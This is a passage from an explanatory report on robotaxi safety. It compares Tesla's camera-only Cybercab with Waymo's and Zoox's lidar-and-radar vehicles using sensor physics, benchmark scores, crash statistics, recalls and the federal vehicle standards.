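| 100 m | 4 pixels | 6.3 m |
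| 150 m | 2.7 pixels | 14 m |

Placing the cameras 1.2 m apart would cut the error at 100 m to about 1 m. But the cameras would have to stay aligned on a body that flexes and warms in the sun. A twist of one hundredth of a degree moves the image by 0.35 pixels, more than the matching error in the table.

These figures illustrate the difficulty and don't measure the Cybercab's performance. Tesla's software uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which can judge distance from many other clues in an image, such as an object's size. With the same focal length, a car 1.8 m wide covers 72 pixels at 50 m and 36 pixels at 100 m. If the network recognises the car's model and estimates its width to within 5%, it can estimate the distance to within about 5%, or 5 m at 100 m.

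Another clue to distance is where an object touches the ground, since on a flat road things farther away appear closer to the horizon. This estimate is sensitive to the car's tilt. For a camera 1.3 m above the road, a tilt of a tenth of a degree that the software doesn't correct shifts the estimated distance of an object at 100 m by about 13 m. Hills cause similar errors. The car's movement also helps, because the camera sees a parked car from different positions as it approaches and passes. Movement helps less when the object is straight ahead or is itself moving.

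A network learns to combine such clues by training on images for which the correct distances are known. Driving can supply many of these distances. Once a car has driven up to an object, software can calculate how far away it was in each earlier frame. In 2022 Tesla presented what it called an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates whether something occupies each one. This lets the car avoid an obstacle that its software can't identify.

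A car can often decide when to brake without knowing how far away an object is. Dividing the width of the object's image by how fast that width is growing gives the time until the car reaches the object at the current closing speed, whatever the object's real size. If the image is 72 pixels wide and growing by 29 pixels a second, the car will reach the object in about 2.5 seconds.

Human eyesight is also poor at measuring long distances. Our eyes are about 6.5 cm apart and can detect angular differences of around 20 seconds of arc, which by the same geometry gives an error of about 15 m at 100 m. People still drive, mostly by using the other clues, so a large depth error doesn't rule out driving with cameras. But software has to infer the distances that lidar measures directly, and the inference is most likely to go wrong with things it has rarely encountered, such as an overturned lorry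 or a load lying across the lane.

Speed is even harder to get from images, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain distances. Radar can measure how fast a car ahead is getting closer from a single measurement, because waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency. At 77 GHz, the shift is about 510 Hz for each metre per second of closing speed.

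### What a second kind of sensor is worth

The main appeal of having two sensing systems is that one can detect what the other misses. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one object in 1,000, and their failures are independent, only one object in a million will be missed by both (0.001 × 0.001).

The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both miss an object once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.001). The remaining independent failures add less than 1% to that. The pair then fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were fully independent. A third sensor barely helps if the same cause disables it too.

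For the same reason, using sensors with different weaknesses can reduce joint failures more than perfecting the ones already on the car. Cutting the share of failures common to both systems from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the joint failure rate to about one in 90,000. Without that cut, both systems would have to become ten times more reliable to reach roughly the same rate.

Two cameras can fail at the same time because low sun can dazzle both, darkness affects both, and a single network that has never learned to recognise some object may miss it in both images. Lidar supplies its own light, and radar isn't affected by light. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, discussed using different kinds of sensor in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School in 2026. According to *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, a forum transcript, he accepted that redundancy doesn't require them, but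 said that a company that needs spare sensors anyway might as well use types that work on different physical principles.

Different sensors can still fail together. Mud can cover a whole pod, and a fault in a shared computer or its software may affect all the sensors at once. Waymo had to pause service in several cities in 2026 because its vehicles struggled to detect flooded roads, according to Electrek. The Jaguars had three kinds of sensor, but none directly measures a puddle's depth.

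Extra sensors also produce more false alarms. If each system reports something that isn't there once in 1,000 times, a car that brakes whenever either one raises an alarm will brake needlessly about twice in 1,000. If it brakes only when both raise an alarm, needless braking becomes very rare, but the car now misses a real object whenever either system does, which is also about twice in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure therefore applies only to a car that brakes for any single alarm. Software can do better than either rule by learning when each sensor is reliable, but it can't eliminate the trade-off.

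### Tesla's case

Tesla's most straightforward argument for cameras is cost. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that a mature American market would need millions of robotaxis, so the price of each one matters, and cameras are cheaper than lidar. But lidar has become much cheaper. Waymo says it has benefited from five years of falling prices as carmakers put lidar in consumer vehicles. The cost argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, when Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary" (Carscoops, 2026).

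In August 2025 Musk argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict with the cameras'. He said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo has since begun carrying passengers on a growing network of freeways, so conflicts between sensors evidently didn't prevent its cars from driving on highways.

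The strength of the objection depends on what the sensors disagree about. Disagreements about distance are easy to resolve. Suppose a camera puts a car at 100 m, give or take 6.3 m, and lidar measures its distance to within 5 cm. The standard way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the camera less than 0.01% of the weight. Disagreements about whether anything is there are much harder to resolve. Lidar may detect a cloud of spray or exhaust as if it were solid, while the camera shows a clear road. A car that always trusted lidar would then brake unnecessarily.

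Older systems made a separate list of objects from each sensor's data and then merged the lists, and this kind of conflict is worst in those systems. Newer ones feed all the readings into one network, which can learn to discount a faint lidar echo in heavy rain unless radar confirms it. Waymo's main model processes all three kinds of sensor data together, according to the transcript of Dolgov's talk. Conflicts can still occur, but training can improve how the model handles them. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes Dolgov as saying that more sensors bring higher performance but also "higher complexity".

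Tesla also has an advantage in training data. Millions of its customers' cars have cameras, so the company can collect video of unusual events from far more places than Waymo's fleet visits. A camera-only robotaxi makes the best use of this video because its sensors closely resemble those on the customers' cars. But customers take over when things go wrong, so their cars' mileage is not the same as experience without a driver. Alvarez reports that the Cybercab fleet had driven one million miles without supervision by its public launch in September 2026. Waymo had passed 200 million. An event that happens once in a million miles would have come up about once for the Cybercabs and about 200 times for Waymo.

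Finally, people drive using their eyes. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dolgov concedes that this is a "proof of existence", but says it only sets a target of roughly matching a human driver. Cameras have the advantage of covering every direction at once and not getting tired. But a person with normal eyesight can make out detail of around a sixtieth of a degree, while a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels records about 35 pixels per degree near the centre of the image. A driver can also move their head to look round a window pillar, or squint and lower the sun visor.

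The stronger reply to the eyesight argument is that human drivers crash, often in the dark or in bad weather. If robotaxis have to be several times safer than people, matching human vision may not be enough. But many human crashes come from drinking, distraction and speeding, and a camera-only car would avoid those without seeing better than a person. It is unclear how much more safety better sensing would add, and neither company has published an answer.

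### Waymo's and Zoox's case

Lidar and radar help Waymo and Zoox most when cameras see poorly. Glare from a low sun may hide a pedestrian from a camera. At night, cameras depend on headlights and street lamps, whereas lidar works just as well without them. Spray from a lorry covers the lens with water and blurs the image. Radar waves pass through fog because they are hundreds of times longer than a typical droplet is wide. Lidar's waves are shorter than the droplets, so the droplets scatter them.

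Fog also impairs lidar, so in the worst conditions a vehicle with cameras, lidar and radar may have only radar working well, and radar can't read a traffic light or a lane marking. As of September 2025, Zoox's plan for driverless operation in Foster City, California, excluded heavy rain, snow, heavy fog and flooded or icy roads, even though its vehicle has all three kinds of sensor. Waymo, by contrast, designed its sixth-generation Driver partly for snowy cities. The additional sensors let both companies operate in a wider range of weather, but each company still has to decide when to stop.

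Tesla says its cars cope with bad weather too. On 7 September 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, posted a video of a Cybercab in the rain with the caption "Tesla Robotaxis work equally well in the rain", according to Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). The video shows that the car can drive in rain, but Tesla hasn't published the comparison of error rates in wet and dry weather needed to show that it drives equally well. NHTSA had already asked the company how its robotaxis would handle sun glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, InsideEVs reported.

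Waymo's evidence has a similar gap. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when engineers left one or more out. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said. That comparison is the right experiment, and Waymo is better placed than anyone to run it. But Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell whether removing lidar makes the system slightly worse or unusable. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the result, since high standards for sensors would hurt Tesla most.

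Dolgov went further, saying that camera-only systems reach a limit on safety long before they are good enough to operate without a human driver, according to Carscoops. Within about a month of that statement, Cybercabs were carrying the public in Austin without one. Tesla can therefore run a driverless service, so if such a limit exists, it must show up in how often the cars crash or need help. The physics supports the weaker claim that adding lidar and radar improves perception, but it doesn't establish how good perception has to be.

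### Public tests of perception

Researchers have compared cameras with other sensors by testing software on shared sets of recordings. One of the most widely used, nuScenes, contains 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. Each recording car had six cameras, five radars and one lidar. The software has to detect vehicles, pedestrians and other objects and locate them in three dimensions. The main measure of accuracy, mean average precision, is higher when the software finds more of the real objects and reports fewer that aren't there, with 100 as a perfect score.

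*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang, Amini and colleagues, 2022) broke down such scores by weather and light. Its system combined cameras and lidar by converting data from both into an overhead map. The paper compared this system with BEVDet, which used only cameras, and CenterPoint, which used only lidar.

| Mean average precision | Sunny | Rainy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras (BEVDet) | 32.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 13.5 |
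| Lidar (CenterPoint) | 62.9 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion) | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.5 | 42.8 |

At night, the camera system lost 60% of its daytime score, compared with 44% for lidar alone and 38% for the two combined. In rain, only the lidar-alone system lost accuracy, so adding cameras helped in these recordings. The results fit Waymo's argument about darkness well, but they don't show that lidar helps cameras in rain.

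Camera software then improved quickly. In 2023 StreamPETR, a camera-only system that remembers objects from earlier frames, scored 67.6 on nuScenes' overall measure, which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed. That was about level with CenterPoint but below the 72.9 that BEVFusion had scored a year earlier. RaCFormer, presented in 2025, reached 70.2 with cameras and radar but no lidar. These systems differ in more than their sensors, so the gaps don't show exactly how much radar or lidar adds. They suggest, however, that better software can make up much of the difference, and that radar, which is cheaper than lidar, is worth having.

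These scores don't reliably show what the Cybercab can do, because the nuScenes cameras record only 1.4 megapixels each and Tesla has far more training video than any university. The test also favours lidar in one way, because it leaves out objects that neither the lidar nor the radar detected, so a camera gets no credit for finding them. It favours cameras in another way, because it scores cars only up to 50 m away and pedestrians only up to 40 m. The stereo error in the earlier example is 1.6 m at 50 m, but four times as large at 100 m, where a car on a fast road needs to start braking for a stationary obstacle.

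## Crashes, recalls and service failures

A robotaxi's crash rate has to be calculated from its crashes and miles driven, not from scores on recorded street scenes. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required American companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while Tesla and Zoox release very little. The evidence on Waymo is therefore much better, but nearly all of it comes from the Jaguar, not the Ojai.

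### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and it counts every crash regardless of who caused it. The totals below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
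|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but not by much. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

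Three serious crashes are few enough that chance could have noticeably affected the estimated reduction. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's researchers have described their method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, from 2025, covered the first 56.7 million miles.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the crash reports that driverless car companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they read the accounts of 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads or with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They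 judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. This judgement is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost identical to Waymo's own figure.

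The two analyses disagree more about San Francisco. IIHS found a 35% reduction there and Waymo found 90%, but Waymo counts only injury crashes and covers a later period. The benchmarks probably explain part of the gap. IIHS averaged the human crash rate over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and where people crash more. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but it strongly affects the result. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

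The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points to two other limits of the IIHS study. First, the study excludes freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo now carries passengers on freeways, so both comparisons omit this part of its service. Second, robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger.

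Empty seats must prevent some injuries, but they can't explain most of the 82% fall in injury crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so empty miles don't lower the count of airbag crashes, which has also fallen by 82%.

### What Tesla and Zoox report

Tesla started its service with about a dozen Model Ys and human safety monitors. It reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The total had passed 40 by November 2026 (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that crashes are increasing faster than miles. Such a rise would not be surprising, since Tesla has moved into new cities and now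 runs cars without monitors.

For most of the first year, outsiders couldn't tell what had happened in these crashes. NHTSA lets companies withhold their written accounts of crashes as confidential business information, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was doing so. In May, Tesla released its accounts of all 17 incidents recorded in Austin by then, according to Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab Involved in First Accident*. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, says the software was not at fault in most of them. That is plausible, because Teoh and colleagues found that driverless vehicles in general were rarely the main cause of their crashes.

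Eight of Tesla's reports involve Cybercabs. Four of the crashes involved driverless cars in Austin, and the others involved test cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. In the milder crashes, one Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, one was hit by another car in a car park, and one crossed a pavement at 3 mph and dropped off the kerb. In the fastest crash, a Cybercab collided with a passenger car at 53 mph, and Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown".

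Press accounts of the injury crashes conflict. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that none of the driverless Cybercabs was moving faster than about 5 mph and that both injury crashes happened in faster, supervised tests. Loynds, however, lists a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital visit.

Tesla's roughly 40 crash reports are not directly comparable with Waymo's hundreds. NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules on trivial contact in June 2025, the same month that Tesla's service opened, so Waymo's older totals include scrapes that Tesla would not have had to report.

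A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right human benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles per mile rather than the number of crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a typical crash involves more than one vehicle. Using 1.9 as the benchmark makes a robotaxi fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

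Zoox has the least crash data of the three. IIHS found ten police-reportable Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, but there is no mileage figure from which to calculate a crash rate. Many of these crashes probably involved the Toyota Highlanders that Zoox used for testing, so they are weak evidence of how safe its purpose-built robotaxi is.

### How far the new vehicles have driven

Waymo doesn't separate the Ojai's miles from the Jaguar's, so any figure for the Ojai is an estimate. Waymo's total grew from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 17 million a month. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in three cities in mid-August. At the same pace, the whole fleet would have driven about 59 million miles from then to the end of November. If the Ojai accounted for 5% of that, it drove about 3 million miles.

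The 5% is a guess, because Waymo's mileage data don't show how many of its vehicles are Ojais. A share of 2% would give 1.2 million miles, and 15% would give 9 million. The estimate also leaves out test drives and the free rides from June to August. Even so, Waymo's fleet covers the estimated 3 million miles in less than a week.

The Cybercab's mileage can be estimated from a better starting point, the one million unsupervised miles that Alvarez reported at its launch in September. If 150 cars each drove 100 miles a day after that, they added 1.3 million miles by the end of November, for a total of 2.3 million. The total would be 1.4 million with 50 cars and 3.6 million with 300. The calculations below use 2 million.

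### The rule of three

A clean record over a short distance proves little, and a simple formula shows how little. Suppose that crashes of a certain kind happen independently, at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then

e^(−*rn*).

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

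upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 3 million miles without a given kind of crash, the Ojai's true rate could still be as high as one per million miles. After 2 million miles without one, the Cybercab's could be as high as 1.5 per million. The rule also gives the distance a vehicle must drive without that kind of crash to show that its rate is below the human rate.

| Crash type | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
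|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 1.06 | 2.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | About 0.012 | 250 million |

The first three rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the cities where it operates, and the last is roughly the national death rate. On these estimates, neither the Ojai nor the Cybercab has driven close to 14 million miles, so it is too early to say that either one prevents serious injuries, even if neither has caused one. A single serious crash also wouldn't prove that the vehicle was dangerous.

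Waymo has passed 250 million miles but says it still has too few to draw conclusions about deaths. The formula assumes no fatal crashes, including those that somebody else causes. With one fatal crash, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and the distance needed to nearly 400 million miles.

The Ojai has already been in a crash involving an injury. NHTSA's files list its base vehicle as the "Zeekr RT". Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a collision in Philadelphia in April 2026 that left someone with a minor injury. An Ojai was pulling away from a traffic light at 5 mph while an SUV was passing it on the left. Platform Aeronaut also lists a crash in the same city two months earlier, in which a lorry's trailer struck a stationary Ojai. Both crashes happened before the public service began, so they fall outside the estimated 3 million miles.

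Comparing the Ojai with the Jaguar is a more useful test. At the fleet's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the Ojai should have had about two in 3 million miles. A van twice as dangerous would have had about four, but one as safe as the Jaguar would have four or more about 14% of the time by chance. Waymo would need about 13 million Ojai miles for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled crash rate. If the Ojai did a quarter of Waymo's driving, it would reach that total in about another two and a half months.

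Until then, the argument that the Ojai is safe depends on its similarity to the Jaguar. It benefits from the experience behind Waymo's software, so it would be surprising if it turned out to be much less safe than the Jaguar. But its cameras, computer and body are all different. Waymo approves new hardware using separate tests before release, rather than relying on the older cars' crash record.

The Cybercab comes closest to showing a lower crash rate than human drivers when only crashes that set off the vehicle's own airbags are counted. Human drivers in Austin have 1.95 such crashes per million miles, so about 1.5 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. If Webtekno is right about the speeds, the driverless crashes were probably too gentle to set off an airbag, but NHTSA publishes crash reports some weeks late. A fleet of 150 Cybercabs would have driven about 1.6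 million miles by mid-October, just over the distance needed, while a fleet of 50 would have driven too little. The conclusion therefore depends on the fleet size, which nobody outside Tesla can check.

The Cybercab's four reported crashes in 1.6 million miles amount to 2.5 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.4. That range includes the 4.06 that IIHS calculated for human drivers, and most of the Cybercab's crashes may not have been serious enough to count in that comparison. It is not yet known whether a driverless Cybercab is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

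### Floods, school buses and smoke

Crash rates don't capture some of the worst behaviour of robotaxis, because a car can drive somewhere it shouldn't without hitting anything. In the United States, companies often correct such faults through a software recall, in which they formally notify NHTSA and update the software, usually without a visit to a garage.

Shortly before the Ojai's launch in May 2026, Waymo suspended service in several cities after some of its vehicles drove into flooded roads, as TTNews' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides* reported. None of the cars' sensors measures water depth, so adding more of them would not have helped. Flood warnings, maps of low-lying roads and a readiness to turn back are more promising, and all are more targeted than suspending service. Waymo has also been cautious with the Ojai, introducing it in cities with favourable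 weather and well-tested traffic, so its early crash record will come from fairly easy conditions.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must usually stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, on some roads even if they are coming the other way. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations that school year, some of them after a software update that Waymo had hoped would fix the problem. The cars more likely failed in deciding how to respond to the buses than in detecting them, since a school bus is large, yellow and brightly lit, and the Jaguar had 29 cameras.

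Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Investigators will want to know when the Waymo first detected the child and how fast a car should go when a child might step out.

Zoox's July 2026 recall is harder to classify. In June, one of its vehicles drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Zoox then recalled 105 robotaxis because their software failed to detect heavy smoke properly and drove into it, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Smoke interferes with cameras and lidar, but radar passes through it and thermal cameras can detect a fire's heat, so the vehicle probably had enough information to detect a hazard.

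One possible cause, though this is speculation, is that reducing false alarms can make the software miss more real hazards. Software that has learned to drive through harmless clouds of exhaust or spray may treat smoke as harmless too.

Zoox's earlier recalls had more to do with prediction and planning. It issued one in May 2025, after one of its vehicles wrongly predicted another car's movement and collided with it in Las Vegas. It issued another in December 2025 because its vehicles could cross the centre line near junctions.

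The fire scene was part of a wider problem. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers that the agency had "identified a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. He described cars that entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA has warned that if such problems appear, it will withdraw the exemption that lets Zoox charge for rides (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

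Being bidirectional ought to help Zoox's vehicle leave an emergency scene quickly. But the software first has to realise that it should leave.

### Tesla's incidents

The most direct evidence about cameras comes from Tesla's consumer cars. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond properly. Such a weakness would matter more in a Cybercab, which has to detect poor visibility and stop safely by itself.

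Much less is known about the Cybercab crash that drew the most attention. In early October 2026, photographs from Philadelphia showed a gold Cybercab missing the outer panel of its left door. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, wrote that nobody knew who was at fault or whether the software was driving. Tesla had no permit for automated vehicles in Pennsylvania, and Loynds later described the Cybercabs there as human-supervised. The missing panel does not necessarily mean the impact was severe, because the Cybercab's plastic skin is held on by fasteners and can come away while the structure underneath stays straight. The photographs show an intact window and no obvious bending, so the impact was probably slow.

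Tesla's remote operators have caused some crashes. By mid-October 2026, NHTSA's data included five crashes in which an operator had taken over a robotaxi. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. However, companies file these reports only after a crash, so the data excludes successful takeovers.

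Five crashes are still enough to show that remote driving has its own risks. An operator sees the street on a screen, with some delay, and usually takes over when the car is already in a difficult position. Waymo's remote staff mostly answer questions and give guidance while the car drives itself. This difference could affect crash rates independently of lidar.

Passengers have reported other incidents. In August 2026, a rider in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi turning into plastic posts around a kerb extension and driving on, as TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reported. Shortly before, Tesla's head of AI had told investors that the service had an "impeccable safety record". The broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson said his Cybercab ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there, according to Potter in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During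 Tesla Cybercab Ride*.

Both accounts fit the concern about cameras, since thin posts are small targets and a car that sometimes misjudges depth might be expected to detect obstacles that aren't there. But cars with lidar also brake for no reason, and every robotaxi relies on its cameras to detect red lights. One passenger's memory of one ride isn't a good basis for choosing between these explanations.

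NHTSA also opened an audit of the Cybercab the day after public rides began. The audit concerns compliance with federal safety rules and was not a response to a crash (6abc Philadelphia, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, 2026).

### Separating sensors from everything else

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles and no serious ones. Tesla also operates there, but even if it published matching figures, a gap between the companies wouldn't measure the value of lidar, because they also use different software and maps and haven't driven the same roads at the same hours. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that the Cybercab avoids highways. Tesla also used to stop its Austin service at 11 p.m. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night,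 so a curfew improves a company's record regardless of how well its sensors work.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 97% fewer injury crashes involving no other vehicle and 96% fewer at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Many single-vehicle crashes happen because people are drunk, tired or speeding, and any robotaxi that obeys the speed limit should avoid most of those. Among rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Good sensors probably help a robotaxi avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but whether it is hit from behind depends much more on the other driver and on how predictably the robotaxi brakes.

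Software can also fail to prevent a crash when the sensors work well. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle with lidar, radar and cameras killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the vehicle had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and didn't predict her path correctly. The safety driver wasn't watching the road.

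Waymo will soon have a cleaner comparison between two of its own vehicles. The Jaguar and the Ojai drive in the same cities, but the Ojai has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar. If the Ojai's crash rate is similar to the Jaguar's once it has driven enough miles, that would suggest Waymo could remove those sensors without causing more crashes. It wouldn't show whether Waymo could remove lidar altogether.

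The most promising way to test whether cameras are Tesla's weak point is to compare each fleet's crash rate at night with its own rate by day. If they are, Tesla's rate should rise more after dark than Waymo's. Dividing each company's night-time rate by its daytime rate removes much of the effect of general caution and easier streets, as long as those are similar by day and night. With 40 Tesla crashes, ten of them at night, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, so only a large weakness would be detectable. Neither company breaks down its published miles by time of day or weather, so outsiders can't do the calculation yet.

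## Steering wheels, pedals and federal safety rules

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags, and most were written when every vehicle had a human driver. No federal rule sets how well a robotaxi must detect its surroundings or drive. The standards cause Waymo little trouble because the Ojai still has a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox and Tesla left both out and took different legal approaches to getting their vehicles on the road.

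Unlike European countries, the United States doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Each maker certifies that its own vehicle meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. The law forbids a company to issue a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know the certificate is materially false or misleading (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

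### Standards that presuppose a driver

The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) names eight standards that Zoox's vehicle doesn't fully meet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the agency's plans, as of 30 July 2026, for seven of those standards and four others.

| Standard | What it presupposes | Partly waived for Zoox | NHTSA's rewrite |
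|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | A driver who can see and reach them | No | Planned |
| 102, gear selection | A driver who needs to see the gear | No | Proposed |
| 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Someone looking through the windscreen | Yes | Proposed |
| 108, lamps | Indicators that cancel as the steering wheel turns back | Yes | Planned |
| 110, tyre information | A driver's door to put the label beside | No | Proposed |
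| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a driver to look in them | Yes | Planned |
| 126, stability control | A steering wheel to turn during the test | No | Planned |
| 135, brakes | A foot pedal | Yes | Proposed |
| 201 and 208, crash protection | Sun visors with airbag warnings | Yes | Planned |
| 205, glass | A driver who needs a clear view | Yes | None listed |

The brake standard is the hardest to get around. It requires that the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A vehicle without a foot control would fail that requirement even if it stopped in half the permitted distance.

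No federal safety standard seems to require a steering wheel as such. Zoox's vehicle has none, and its exemption doesn't cover any rule that calls for one, although Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) described steering wheels as "still required for now". The stability standard comes closest to requiring one, and Zoox must have found another way to meet it. NHTSA has confirmed that no standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Truck Parts & Service's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026). The legal trouble comes from the missing brake pedal and mirrors, and from several smaller items.

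### What the Ojai's wheel avoids, and what it costs

Because the Ojai has a steering wheel and pedals, it can go through ordinary certification. Waymo therefore has no annual vehicle limit and no exemption that NHTSA could withdraw, although it must still report crashes and carry out recalls. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* drew the same contrast between Zoox's vehicles and Waymo's current fleet. The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, which restricts Chinese and Russian vehicle technology, applies regardless of a vehicle's controls.

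Waymo hasn't published what the steering wheel and pedals cost. They take up one seat in five, but few riders would miss that seat because most travel alone or in pairs. If the seat and controls were removed, the empty floor might be more useful than the seat, as room for luggage or a folded wheelchair.

A steering wheel with its airbag, a column, pedals and mirrors probably cost a large carmaker a few hundred dollars. That is a rough guess, but the amount must be small compared with the price of the van. The van needs motors to steer and pumps to apply the brakes even without manual controls. The wheel and mirrors of the Ojai prototype are removable, and Waymo could order later Ojais without them if NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards.

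### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox first tried the route Tesla is trying now, certifying in June 2022 that its vehicle met the existing standards. It argued that compliance was simpler for a company with a single vehicle model and a single use. NHTSA had doubts after seeing public pictures of the vehicle, and its inspection found "multiple noncompliances", InsideEVs reported. Zoox never conceded that the vehicle was noncompliant. In June 2025 it told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but it still asked for an exemption.

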